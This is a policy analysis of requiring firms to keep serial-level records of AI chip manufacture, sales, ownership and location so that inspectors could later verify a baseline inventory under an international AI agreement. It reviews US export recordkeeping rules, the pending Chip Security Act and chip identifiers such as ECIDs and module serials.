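# Mandatory retention of AI chip sale, ownership and location records for later verification

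## What the records are for and where the idea came from

AI chips are processors built or mainly used for training and running large AI models in data centers, such as Nvidia's H100 and Google's TPU. A retention mandate would require the firms that make, sell and operate these chips to keep specified records for a set time and produce them on lawful demand. The records are meant for use some years from now, if governments agree to limit or monitor AI development. Inspectors would then need to establish how many AI chips exist, who has them and where they are. This first count, called the baseline inventory, would be the starting point for all later monitoring.

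Nobody outside the industry can make such a count today with much precision. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) summarizes what is publicly known, using figures from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI computing. Of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller known firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Even less is publicly known about where the chips are. Epoch AI identified the buildings that house 15% of the total, though it was looking only for large sites. Satellites reliably detect facilities above roughly 10 megawatts, enough to power some 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

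States joining an agreement would declare most of their chips themselves. Inspectors would want independent evidence to check those declarations, such as old sales records. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, a set of notes to a draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, lists distributors' sales records among the tools a government could use to find chips on its own territory, along with mandatory reporting of clusters larger than 16 H100s and interviews with technicians. This assumes that distributors still have the records, but an inspector in 2033 could not recover files that a distributor deleted in 2028.

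### The path of one chip

TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs), prints the H100's circuits on silicon wafers. Its production records cover each batch of wafers and the number of usable dies, or individual pieces of silicon, that the batch yielded. Machines then cut up the wafer, and a packager mounts each die beside high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make. Packaging and testing records show which dies passed and which finished parts they became. By this point, each part has a unique identifier, which the maker may print on the product, store in firmware or fuse into the silicon.

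Nvidia, which designs the chips, sells the finished parts and keeps records of the order, invoice, shipment and any warranty. A server maker then mounts the chips, commonly eight H100s to a machine, and its build record links each chip's identifier to the server's serial number. Most commercial documents after this point refer to servers, so without the build record, an invoice for 200 such servers does not identify any of the 1,600 chips inside them.

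A distributor adds its own purchase and sales invoices, shipping documents and, if the goods cross a border, customs and export papers. The data-center operator logs the server on arrival, enters it in an asset register with its rack position, and later records repairs, moves and disposal. A second-hand sale may leave an invoice or no record at all. The last record should be a certificate of destruction, but *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) lists falsely reporting that chips were sent to be melted down as one way a state could cheat. Some chips skip most of these steps. Google designs TPUs largely for its own data centers, so many of them never change owner and have no sales invoice.

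Laid end to end, these documents form a chain of custody, the unbroken sequence of recorded holders from factory to scrapping. They can do so only if they are serial-level records, meaning records that identify each individual chip or server, as opposed to totals by model and quantity. The difference shows in reconciliation, the sum that an inspector would eventually do:

unaccounted chips = chips made − (chips located + chips retired + chips lost)

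Totals show an inspector how many chips are unaccounted for, while serial-level records also identify each missing chip and its last recorded holder, who is the obvious person to question. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) applies a similar rule to unfinished chips. If wafers or dies go missing, it holds whoever last had them responsible.

AI chips are easiest to track at the start of the supply chain and become harder to trace with each resale. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) judge that a cheat would struggle to build a secret factory for untraced "ghost chips" anywhere near the state of the art. In 2023 Shavit worried about the next step, packaging, because packaging plants were less concentrated than foundries, but Koopmanschap and Barten now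 describe TSMC as dominant in packaging frontier AI chips too. Inspectors could therefore verify the number of chips made more reliably than any later figure.

### Four measures that are easy to confuse

Suppose that in 2028 a cloud company sells a server with eight H100s to a broker, who sells it on to a laboratory.

Under **retention**, the three parties each keep their own papers and no official sees them. An investigator in 2033 would get the broker's name from the cloud company, then the laboratory's name from the broker. Under **reporting**, the sellers also send an authority a notice of each sale, which is accurate as of that day if the seller was honest. A **registry** is a central database of who holds each chip and where. Its operator updates the entry for those eight chips at each sale, so an official can look up the current holder without asking anybody. **Location verification**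 checks the chip itself. Either an inspector visits the laboratory, or the chip responds to signals from servers in known places and the delay puts an upper limit on its distance from them.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) describes two ways of checking chips, low-tech site visits and high-tech remote signals. Visits could begin almost immediately but require access to the building. Remote checks depend on the security of the chip. Scher and Thiergart (2024) explain in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that anyone who extracts the private key a chip uses to identify itself can fake its location. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes the Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require security mechanisms on powerful chips before export, possibly including periodic check-ins with a server. Such check-ins would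 show a chip's current location but not its past owners.

Reports can also lack the detail an inspector needs. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report the existence, location and total computing power of large clusters, which was not enough to identify a particular chip.

The measures also differ in who holds the records. Retention leaves them with the companies, while a registry needs an agency or some other body to hold them. *ohgood a coordination body for compute governance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sketches an organization for that job. The measures still depend on one another, because a registry is compiled from reports, and an auditor who doubts a report needs the records behind it.

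### From a directory of owners to a registry

Shavit wanted a way for rival governments to check that nobody was secretly training a very large model. Inspectors would pick chips at random and examine logs of what the chips had computed. To draw a fair sample, they would need a complete list of chips and owners, so in March 2023 he proposed a "chip-owner directory". An international consortium would track each chip from the wafer onwards, record its identifier and first owner, and update the entry whenever someone resold or damaged the chip. The same random inspections would show whether the directory was accurate. Old records would not have been enough, because inspectors sampling from an outdated list would look for chips in the wrong places.

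Baker's study, from the same year, drew on nuclear arms control. States that join the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the declarations. Baker described an equivalent for chips, in which states would notify an international organization of the existence, location, specifications and identifiers of their advanced AI chips and of the machines that make them, with regular updates. He presented this to show that methods with a historical precedent could work, and said explicitly that it was not a policy suggestion.

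A 2023 essay in Asterisk magazine brought the idea to a wider audience. It argued that the technical problem is modest, since manufacturers already tag these chips with unique numbers and registries exist for cars, shares and fissile material, and that the hard part is coordination. In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues proposed a more commercial version, in which chip producers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer to a ledger. Auditors could search the ledger for diverted chips and use it to assign liability. Sastry and colleagues were also the most uneasy about the idea, asking what an oppressive government might do with the information and whether small consumers could be exempt.

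By November 2024, when Scher and Thiergart catalogued the components of verification, a "chip ownership and location registry" was a standard item. Owners would register their chips and the chips' locations with a central regulator and update the entry at every sale. Scher and Thiergart rated the registry highly feasible within a year, but their ratings assume political will on the scale of the US response to the September 11 attacks, and they had low confidence in most of the ratings. They also noted that millions of AI chips already existed and that, to their knowledge, nobody had tracked them centrally.

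Later proposals differ in scope. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that a registry could begin with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes collecting production volumes, specifications and sales records from chipmakers. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have an international body track new chips through production, sale, transfer and installation.

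All of these authors want an authority to hold current information, and none of them asks for retention as such. Of the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared in their survey, seven include a chip location registry and six include tracking of chip production, but their list of policies has no entry for preserving past records. Two ideas come close to retention. Scher and Thiergart list chain of custody, in which firms would document each transfer and storage of components, as a building block separate from the registry. Naci Cankaya's *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips it made* starts from records that the foundry already has and proposes a way to expose later changes to them.

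### The smaller first step, and what it may be worth

A retention mandate is a registry without its most contentious parts, the central database and the regulator who watches it. It costs less than a full registry, and some of it is already law. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), requires exporters to keep certain transaction records. The mandate would also leave commercially sensitive data where it is now. Sastry and colleagues warned that a regulator who gathered companies' reports of their computing use would become a uniquely attractive target for spies. A central list of every large chip owner would carry some of the same danger.

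Baker argues for starting small because he found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. Nonproliferation inspections covered research reactors before they covered all of a state's nuclear facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before the long-range ones. Negotiators also objected repeatedly to IAEA proposals that would have required new national laws, although one expert who reviewed Baker's study doubted that this was much of an obstacle. Baker therefore recommends building an incomplete system early, with powers that governments can extend once they have the political will. His argument applies only partly to record retention, because he had in mind a system that includes verification, and a duty to keep files gives inspectors no practice. But it does settle in advance who must keep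 which records and in what format, which would be slow to legislate in a crisis.

Ordinary commercial records have contradicted a government's account before. When the IAEA asked Syria about certain suspect materials, Syria said they were for shielded radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents gave the intended use as acid filtration. Nobody had written those documents for arms inspectors, and they were useful because someone had kept them.

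However, records that nobody has checked may be worth little when someone finally opens them. In Shavit's scheme, an inspector asks to see a chip, so a mistake comes to light while the chip and the staff who handled it are still there. A company required only to keep records could mistype identifiers for six years without anyone noticing. By the time an auditor found out, the broker might have closed and the server might have been scrapped. AI chips also typically last only a few years, according to If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, so if the agreement is slow to come, much of the archive will describe hardware that no longer runs.

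Deliberate falsification is a harder problem than carelessness. Scher and Thiergart assume opponents who might spend billions of dollars to defeat verification, and they warn that basic serial numbers do not withstand an adversary. The Asterisk essay calls the manufacturers' numbers relatively hard to remove. Both can be right, since a reseller hiding a few servers has far fewer means than a state. Cankaya observes that even records at the start of the chain are vulnerable, because an employee working with smugglers could alter the foundry's own database.

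Nuclear verification also provides a discouraging precedent. Under the IAEA's older agreements, inspectors concentrated on the facilities that states had declared, and Baker reports that the system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq ran a secret weapons program in buildings next to declared sites, and outsiders discovered it only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. A retention mandate has the same weakness, because smugglers will not keep the records that honest distributors do.

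Even so, the smuggler bought the chips from someone. If that seller kept an invoice with the identifiers on it, an inspector would know which chips are missing, when they were last recorded and who last acknowledged holding them. If the seller, shipper and buyer each had to keep a copy, anyone who wanted to falsify the transfer would have to alter all three. Without any retained records, the inspector could only estimate how many chips are missing and would not know whom to investigate first.

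## What existing and pending law already preserves

US export law already requires many sellers to keep the kind of invoice an inspector would want. The requirement is in part 762 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the *Recordkeeping* rules of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The January 2021 edition covers exports from the United States, any later re-export or diversion that the company knows about, and other transactions subject to the EAR, along with most of the negotiations behind them. BIS has since amended part 762, including in chip rules of January 2025 and November 2026, so a drafter would also need the current wording.

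### The exporter's own files

The list of documents includes contracts, correspondence, notes, account books and financial records, and ends with a catch-all for other papers about the transaction that a party has "made or obtained". The catch-all covers paperwork that already exists but doesn't require anyone to create more. An exporter must keep an invoice that gives a serial number for each of 200 servers, but if the invoice says only "200 servers", the exporter has no duty to add the serial numbers. Server makers often put serial numbers on packing lists for their own convenience, so a fair amount of serial-level data probably survives, though they could stop listing them at any time.

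Part 762 requires anyone who exports certain firearms or short-barreled shotguns to keep a record of the serial number, make, model and caliber. The same duty applies to any other party to the transaction who creates or receives that information. BIS could extend this requirement to AI chips by adding a chip's unique identifier to the list. The amendment would be short, but it would require a large change from distributors who now sell by model and quantity.

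BIS also lists 36 kinds of documents that companies may throw away. Most are trivial, such as check request forms, but the list includes inspection certificates and warranty certificates. A warranty certificate is one of the few commercial documents likely to link a particular serial number to a named customer. BIS evidently recognized this for guns, because companies may throw away warranty certificates for chips but must keep those for certain firearms when the address on the certificate is outside the United States.

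Even a record that survives may be hard to find. A company that stores its files as scanned images must be able to retrieve everything about a transaction by the name of a party, a country involved or a document's reference number, but it does not have to be able to search by serial number. If an inspector found an unexplained server in 2033 and gave its serial number to the likely sellers, they might have no quick way to tell whether they had sold it. The inspector would do better to start from a suspected buyer and work through that buyer's purchases.

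Everyone under US jurisdiction who takes part in the transaction as principal or agent, including the freight forwarder, must keep these records, so several companies should hold records of the same sale. Part 762 also applies to people abroad if another provision of the EAR requires them to keep records.

US export controls can cover chips that never enter the United States. TSMC makes the H100 in Taiwan, and a server maker there may ship it directly to Malaysia. BIS still treats the chip as subject to the EAR under the foreign direct product rule, which covers certain goods made abroad with US technology. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a chip under this rule remains subject to the EAR after someone builds it into a foreign-made server. Part 762 therefore covers Nvidia's records of the sale, though a small reseller in Kuala Lumpur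 may not know about the rule.

On the natural reading, part 762 does not apply to a sale inside the United States, such as a Texas distributor selling servers to an Ohio data center, because nothing is exported. A lawyer could argue that the phrase "other transactions subject to the EAR" covers such a sale, since goods located in the United States are subject to the EAR. But BIS illustrates the phrase with services for foreign weapons programs and does not mention ordinary domestic trade. Both companies will presumably keep invoices for their accountants and the tax authorities, but they have no duty to record which servers were sold.

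This also weakens the records of chips that are exported later. If the data center in Ohio sells its servers to a broker in 2029 and the broker exports them in 2030, Part 762 applies to the broker's export. The broker's file might include the purchase from Ohio, but the record of the original sale by the Texas distributor could be gone, along with any evidence of how many servers the data center originally bought.

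BIS officials can ask a company in the United States for its records and subpoena them if it refuses, and the Commerce Department can ask a court to enforce the subpoena. Companies abroad must produce their records on request. Once a government agency has asked for a record, the holder may not destroy it without that agency's written permission, even after the usual five-year retention period ends. International inspectors could not use these powers, which belong to the US government, so an agreement would need either a new US law or an arrangement for BIS to collect the files and pass them on.

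### What companies send to BIS

Since 19 November 2026, BIS has also required some exporters to report their sales every month. The requirement comes from an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The rule requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will divert them. It waives the license for recipients with a headquarters or ultimate parent company in the United States, provided that the exporter reports the transaction under a new § 743.10 of the EAR.

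The report is due on the first business day of the following month. According to the National Law Review, it must name the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any further end users. It must also give the product's export classification, name, stock code and TPP, as well as the quantity and date. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives essentially the same list. Neither list includes serial numbers, so the rule probably doesn't require them. A law firm's summary can leave things out, but these are detailed enough to include the stock code, and a lawyer advising exporters would be unlikely to overlook a duty to list thousands of identifiers every month.

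The reports would still help an inspector count chips. TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations, and an H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. If two distributors each sent 800 H100s to an American cloud company's site in Malaysia, BIS would receive two reports, from which an inspector could work out that the site had received 1,600 chips with a combined TPP of about 25 million. If the inspector later found 1,500 chips there, at least 100 would be missing. The inspector could not tell from the reports which distributor had sold the missing chips, or whether the 1,500 were the ones delivered, because the owner might have sold 400 and brought in 300 from elsewhere.

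The reports should also show some later movements. The license requirement covers transfers within each of the five countries, so a resale from one American-owned company to another in Malaysia would need its own report, but an owner would not have to report scrapping a server or moving it to another room. Anyone who wants the reports to include serial numbers can ask for this in comments on the rule, which BIS is accepting until 19 January 2027.

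When an exporter needs a license, BIS has the application. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule restores license requirements for three groups of countries that BIS treats with more caution, including China. The government's copy of an application may be the only one, because part 762 excuses companies from keeping documents they filed through BIS's electronic system. A license shows what BIS allowed, which may differ from what the exporter shipped. Sales to a German or Japanese company normally need neither a license nor a monthly report. Their details stay in the seller's files, apart from the electronic declaration that exporters file when goods leave the United States. A server shipped from Taiwan to Germany does not leave from the United States, so no declaration is filed for it.

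The November rule creates a different kind of record, about the customers of foreign data centers. An exporter now needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power (roughly 760 H100s) to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that exporters must obtain, and be able to produce, information about the checks the data center makes on its customers and their owners. If the data center cannot or will not supply this information, BIS presumes the exporter knew of the forbidden use. Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to such companies have 90 days to get a license to continue.

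These files could be very useful to an investigator who wants to know who trained a particular model, since the company that owns a chip is often not the one using it. They are of limited help for a baseline inventory because they describe customers, and an exporter could satisfy BIS without recording any chip identifiers.

Two earlier rules add less. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) presumes that certain advanced chips are controlled data-center chips, and lets foundries and packagers overcome the presumption in specified ways, some of which involve attesting to the finished chip's characteristics. It also requires foundries to report to BIS on work for designers with "authorized" status, a provisional standing below "approved". The system is still in operation. In April 2026 the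 Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) extended the deadline for designers to apply for approval to 31 December, and the November rule narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption. These records would help an inspector establish who ordered advanced chips from a foundry, but they do not show which data center the chips went to.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, allowed case-by-case licensing of sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200. It changed the parts of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) on licensing but not the general parts on reporting and recordkeeping. It therefore adds mostly license applications to the preserved records, and perhaps not many, because Nvidia has since said it stopped selling licensed H200s.

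### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon give the Commerce Department, of which BIS is part, the power to build something close to a registry. The Chip Security Act, a bill on security mechanisms for exported chips, would grant that power. Its supporters have attached it to the annual defense act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. By mid-October the House had passed its version of the defense act and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) surveys both texts. On 4 December Maggie Eastland reported for Bloomberg that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent the bill needed, had agreed to include it in the final package. Her sources said that the bill had undergone "minimal changes". By then it had remained in the package through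 the merging of the House and Senate versions, the stage at which the White House usually lobbies for last changes. The negotiators had not yet released the text, and both chambers still had to vote.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered in the House on 28 June, would let the Secretary of Commerce "maintain a record" of covered products, including the location and current end user of each. The Secretary could demand information for that record from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting the products. The amendment never mentions serial numbers, but the words "each such product" imply serial-level records, since Commerce could not otherwise tell one H100 from another.

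The word "may" leaves all of this to the Secretary's discretion, so a Secretary who saw no need for the record, or had no staff to run it, could lawfully decline to create it. The amendment also sets no retention period. It refers to the "current" end user, which describes a database that officials update. If they overwrite the old entry each time a server is sold, the database would lose the chain of custody. Commerce could prevent this by writing its regulations into the EAR and adding these records to those that part 762 requires companies to keep, but the amendment does not oblige it to.

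Chips already abroad are a harder case. The Secretary may verify the ownership and location of a product that "has been exported", which covers past sales. But the power to demand information applies to products "being exported", re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. A company that bought chips in 2024 and has kept them since might argue that it does not have to give Commerce any information. Records for these older chips are the most likely to disappear soon.

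As written, the defense act would make the security mechanism compulsory. Commerce would have 210 days from enactment to study the options and report to Congress, 270 days to propose regulations and a year to bring them into force. If the act became law at the end of December 2026, the requirement would apply to exporters by the end of 2027. The mechanism could be software through which a chip answers signals from a trusted server, but regular on-site audits or inventories would also qualify. So would regular statements by an American company that all its chips are accounted for, if Commerce finds that the company securely controls their operation, repair and disposal.

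These two low-tech options could produce either very good records or very poor ones. An auditor who reads every identifier at a site and files the list creates the dated, serial-level inventory that a later inspector would need. An American cloud company that signs a statement saying "all accounted for" presumably has a similar list, but Commerce might receive only the statement. A drafter could go much of the way toward turning the act into a retention mandate by requiring companies to keep the list behind each audit and statement.

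Commerce could waive any requirement of the act if it found that the mechanisms unduly burdened American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and that existing export powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification. Foundries that do not design the chips they make, such as TSMC, would be exempt from the mechanism requirements. They may still have to supply information, because the recordkeeping power covers people involved in "manufacture" and the exemption mentions only the mechanisms. A foundry's lawyers might disagree with that reading.

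### The dispute over tracking

Industry has objected mainly that the technology is unproven. Eastland reports that Nvidia and other companies in an industry group called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it will require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies whose main business is renting out AI computing power, to run its Fleet Intelligence program. The program can show US government auditors where a customer's processors are. Three days later, senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the company's compliance with export controls. The announcement makes it difficult for Nvidia to keep saying that tracking cannot be done, although it does not show that the software would work against a customer determined to fool it.

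Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, described its aim modestly, saying that any chip leaving the country should be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". In concessions to the industry, Huizenga's text does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence or a physical change to the hardware, and it requires Commerce to consult companies and analyze the costs before choosing a mechanism. Because audits and signed statements also qualify, Commerce could carry out the act even if remote tracking worked badly.

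The industry's objection about signals from chips has little force against a retention mandate, because sales invoices and asset registers are ordinary business records that companies already keep in some form. Objections about cost and confidentiality would still apply, and the worry about foreign competitors who face no such duty might too. The sponsors' goal, as Warren describes it, also requires much less detail than an inspector's. A tag that reveals the country would be enough to catch a chip that has gone to China, but an inspector taking a baseline inventory needs to know who owns the chip and which building it is in.

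Other critics think the bill is too weak. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticizes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March because inspections were optional and only "periodic". If a company knows when the auditors are coming, it can move incriminating equipment out of the building first. Rehman also thought the deadlines were far too long and noted that the original bill of May 2025 had shorter ones. Rehman claims no legal experience, but the point about inspections is sound, and the June text has the same wording. Retained sales records would partly make up for this weakness. If a seller's file shows that a site bought 2,000 particular chips, inspectors can tell that some are missing even if the company hides 500 of them only for the day of the inspection.

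The June text is also weaker than the March one on how reliable verification must be. In March, the committee wanted the mechanism to allow reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". Huizenga's June amendment requires this only "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" that Commerce sends to Congress. An unenthusiastic department could therefore recommend something undemanding and then comply with its own recommendation. The negotiators may have changed this wording again.

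Under Huizenga's text, nothing in the act directs Commerce to apply its requirements to chips in the United States, an exclusion that would matter more to a future agreement than any of the above. It suits a law meant to keep American chips out of China, which is also the purpose of the November rule. But an agreement between rival governments would have to count the chips on both sides, and China would presumably want evidence about American data centers above all. The United States is building records of what it sells to foreigners and what its companies own abroad, while the chips those companies buy and use at home go largely unrecorded. A retention mandate that simply extended export law would have the same gap, so a drafter would need to cover domestic sales expressly.

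### Europe, Taiwan and China

Other jurisdictions also organize their records around exports. The EU's 2021 Dual-Use Regulation requires exporters of controlled goods to keep records of the goods, the quantity, the consignee and, where known, the end user, but it does not require serial numbers. Taiwan requires a permit to export strategic high-tech goods, so its trade authorities should hold information on buyers and intended uses. That information could be valuable because many AI chips and servers originate there.

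China's Export Control Law of 2020 requires exporters of controlled goods to supply certificates of the end user and end use. An inspector would learn little from these certificates about the Nvidia chips that China has imported, or about Chinese-made chips that stay in the country. For the imported chips, the best records outside the Chinese government's control are probably those of foreign sellers. If the chips were smuggled, those records end with the last seller who recorded sales honestly.

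| Law | Holder of the records | Level of detail | Territory | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAR part 762 | Exporters, agents and other parties to the sale | Whatever their papers contain; serial numbers compulsory only for guns | Exports from the US and other transactions subject to the EAR, some of them wholly abroad | Ordinary sales inside the US; identifiers that nobody wrote down |
| EAR § 743.10, November 2026 | BIS | Parties, product, TPP, quantity and date; no serial numbers in the law firms' lists | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, for US-headquartered recipients | Cannot identify a missing chip |
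| EAR § 744.24, November 2026 | Exporters, with information from foreign data centers | Checks on the data center's customers and their owners | Data centers abroad | Describes users of computing power, not individual chips |
| BIS foundry rule, January 2025 | Foundries, packagers and BIS | Designer and characteristics of the chip | Advanced chip production subject to the EAR | Does not follow chips to their owners |
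| Chip Security Act, text of June 2026 (pending) | Commerce Department, if it chooses | Location and current end user of each product | Outside the US | Discretionary; no retention period; excludes chips in the US |
| EU Dual-Use Regulation | Exporters | Goods, quantity, consignee and known end user | Exports from the EU | No duty to record serial numbers |
| Taiwanese export permits | Trade authorities | Buyer and intended use | Exports from Taiwan | Later resales abroad |
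| China's Export Control Law | Exporters and the authorities | End user and end use | Exports from China | Chips that China imports, or makes and uses at home |

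## Deciding what to record and who must record it

Export law mostly preserves whatever companies happen to write down, so a retention mandate would have to specify what a record must contain. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a starting point. Its register would list the location, type and quantity of all AI chips in monitored facilities, their interconnects (the links that join chips into a cluster) and their unique identifiers "where available". That list suits inspectors who already have access to the chips and can track them from then on, but an inspector who arrives years later also needs to know where each chip came from. The mandate should also omit "where available", because those words would excuse any company that had not recorded the identifiers.

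### The minimum record

Each time something happens to a chip, the responsible company would make an entry with these fields:

| Field | What the company enters | Why an inspector needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identifier | Module serial number, which the designer links to the code in the die | Separates this chip from others of the same model |
| Board and server serials | Numbers of the board and server that hold the chip | Many invoices name only the server |
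| Model and performance | For example, H100, TPP about 15,800 | Converts a count of chips into computing power |
| Seller and buyer | Legal names and company registration numbers | Identifies the previous and next holder |
| Ultimate owner | The company or person that controls the buyer | Connects purchases made through different subsidiaries |
| Site | Street address and building | Tells the inspector where to look |
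| Event and date | For example, "installed, 3 March 2028" | Puts the entries in order |
| Supporting document | Number of the invoice, waybill or repair ticket | Lets an auditor compare the entry with another company's copy |

Recording the model name alongside the TPP is useful because later regulators may care about properties that TPP leaves out. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security sorted chips for its China licensing policy by memory bandwidth as well as TPP. If the record names the model, anyone can look up the chip's memory bandwidth later.

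Companies will find the ultimate owner and the site hardest to record correctly. A seller usually knows only what the buyer declares, and a buyer who wants to hide can set up a shell company. Ownership may be complicated even when the buyer is honest, since some cloud companies put their chips into a separate subsidiary that borrows against them. The entry should therefore record who supplied the owner's name and on what evidence. The seller's delivery address may be a warehouse or a freight forwarder's depot, in which case only the data center's operator can later supply the real site.

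### Identifiers from the die to the server

Factories assemble an AI server in stages and add an identifier at most of them. The lowest-level identifier is the electronic chip ID (ECID), which the foundry writes into the die while testing the wafer. Cankaya explains that a machine does this by blowing a pattern of microscopic fuses in the silicon. The pattern typically encodes the production lot, the wafer and the die's coordinates on that wafer, so no two dies should share a code. An inspector can read the code without opening the chip's package by connecting an adapter to four or five test pins on the circuit board.

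The ECID has been part of an industry standard since 2013. Cankaya infers that TSMC uses it, or an equivalent of its own, on AI chips. This is reasonable because a foundry needs such a code to trace defects back to a wafer. It is less certain that outsiders could read the code on a working H100, because chip designers often lock the test pins on finished products. A drafter would need to ask Nvidia whether they could, and might have to require the company to give inspectors access.

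*Towards the Avoidance of Counterfeit Memory* (2019) calls the ECID susceptible to tampering, while Cankaya considers it very hard to alter at scale. A blown fuse cannot be restored, so an attacker can garble the code by blowing more fuses but cannot freely choose a new one. Writing a chosen code would require dissolving the package, rebuilding circuits with a focused ion beam and resealing the chip well enough to fool a laboratory. But a garbled code may be enough for a smuggler, because an inspector would see that someone had tampered with the chip but could not identify the chip or its seller from the code.

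*Quantifiable Assurance* (2022) describes a backup, the physical unclonable function. This is a circuit whose output depends on tiny random manufacturing variations, which gives each chip a fingerprint that is hard to copy. The fingerprint would help only if the maker had measured and stored it before the chip left the factory.

A chip may also contain more than one large die, as Nvidia's Blackwell chips do with two. The record must list both dies' codes under one chip identifier. Otherwise, an inspector working from the foundry's files would expect twice as many chips as exist. *Reward-based Blockchain Infrastructure for 3D IC Supply Chain Provenance* (2024), which deals with chips assembled from several dies, proposes recording transfers of both the separate dies and the finished parts.

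The next layer is the module, a removable circuit board that carries one packaged chip. Nvidia prints a serial number on each module and also stores it electronically, so an operator can collect thousands of serial numbers over the network in minutes. This makes the module serial number the most practical identifier for everyday records, but it is easier to fake than an ECID because a thief can replace the label and altered software can report a false number. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests using serial numbers as a first screen, then having a powered-on chip prove its identity with a secret key built into it, which a copied label or an empty casing could not do.

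Eight modules plug into a board with its own serial number, and the board goes into a server. The server's serial number appears on a label on the case and in the memory of its management controller. Technicians can rewrite the stored number with service tools, and have a good reason to when they replace a faulty motherboard. Neither the board's number nor the server's is physically tied to the chips, because anyone can pull out the modules and leave the board and server behind.

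Avellar and Grunewald recount a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. In it, US prosecutors allege that smugglers used non-working replica servers to stand in for machines that had already gone to China. The replicas allegedly had manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, so an inspector who only compared the stickers with a list would have found nothing wrong.

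### A repair that spoils the record

An honest company can produce a false record too. Suppose a data center in Ohio buys a server in 2027, and the server maker's build record lists modules 1 to 8. In 2028 module 5 fails under warranty. The data center sends it back and receives module 9, and a technician notes "GPU replaced" beside the server's serial number. Nvidia repairs module 5 and sends it to a customer in Texas as a refurbished spare.

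An inspector who opens the Ohio server in 2033 finds module 9, which is not in the build record, and cannot find module 5, which is listed there. In Texas, another inspector finds a chip that is listed as being in Ohio. Both discoveries look like smuggling, although nobody has done anything wrong. If the companies had kept records for each module, four entries would have prevented the confusion: module 5 removed in Ohio, module 9 installed in Ohio, module 5 received by Nvidia, and module 5 shipped to Texas.

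Such repairs are common enough to matter. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. If chips elsewhere failed at the same rate and independently of one another, about one in six eight-chip servers would contain a replacement after five years. In a fleet of 10 million chips, technicians would replace about 45,000 a year. If nobody recorded these replacements, a smuggler could hide stolen chips among the many mismatches between the records and the installed chips.

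*ICtoken* (2024) proposes linking chips, boards and devices by calculating a board's identifier from the identifiers of its chips, and a device's identifier from those of its boards. Swapping one module would change the result, so an inspector who repeated the calculation would notice. A lawful repair would also change it, so the company would still have to record the repair.

### The events that create an entry

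The chain of records has to begin at manufacture, because a mandate covering only sales would miss Google's TPUs and the chips that Amazon and Microsoft design for themselves. In a 2024 study of chip registration, Convergence Analysis found that most designers other than Nvidia and AMD sold access to their chips through the cloud and kept the hardware. For these companies, records of manufacture and installation would take the place of sales invoices.

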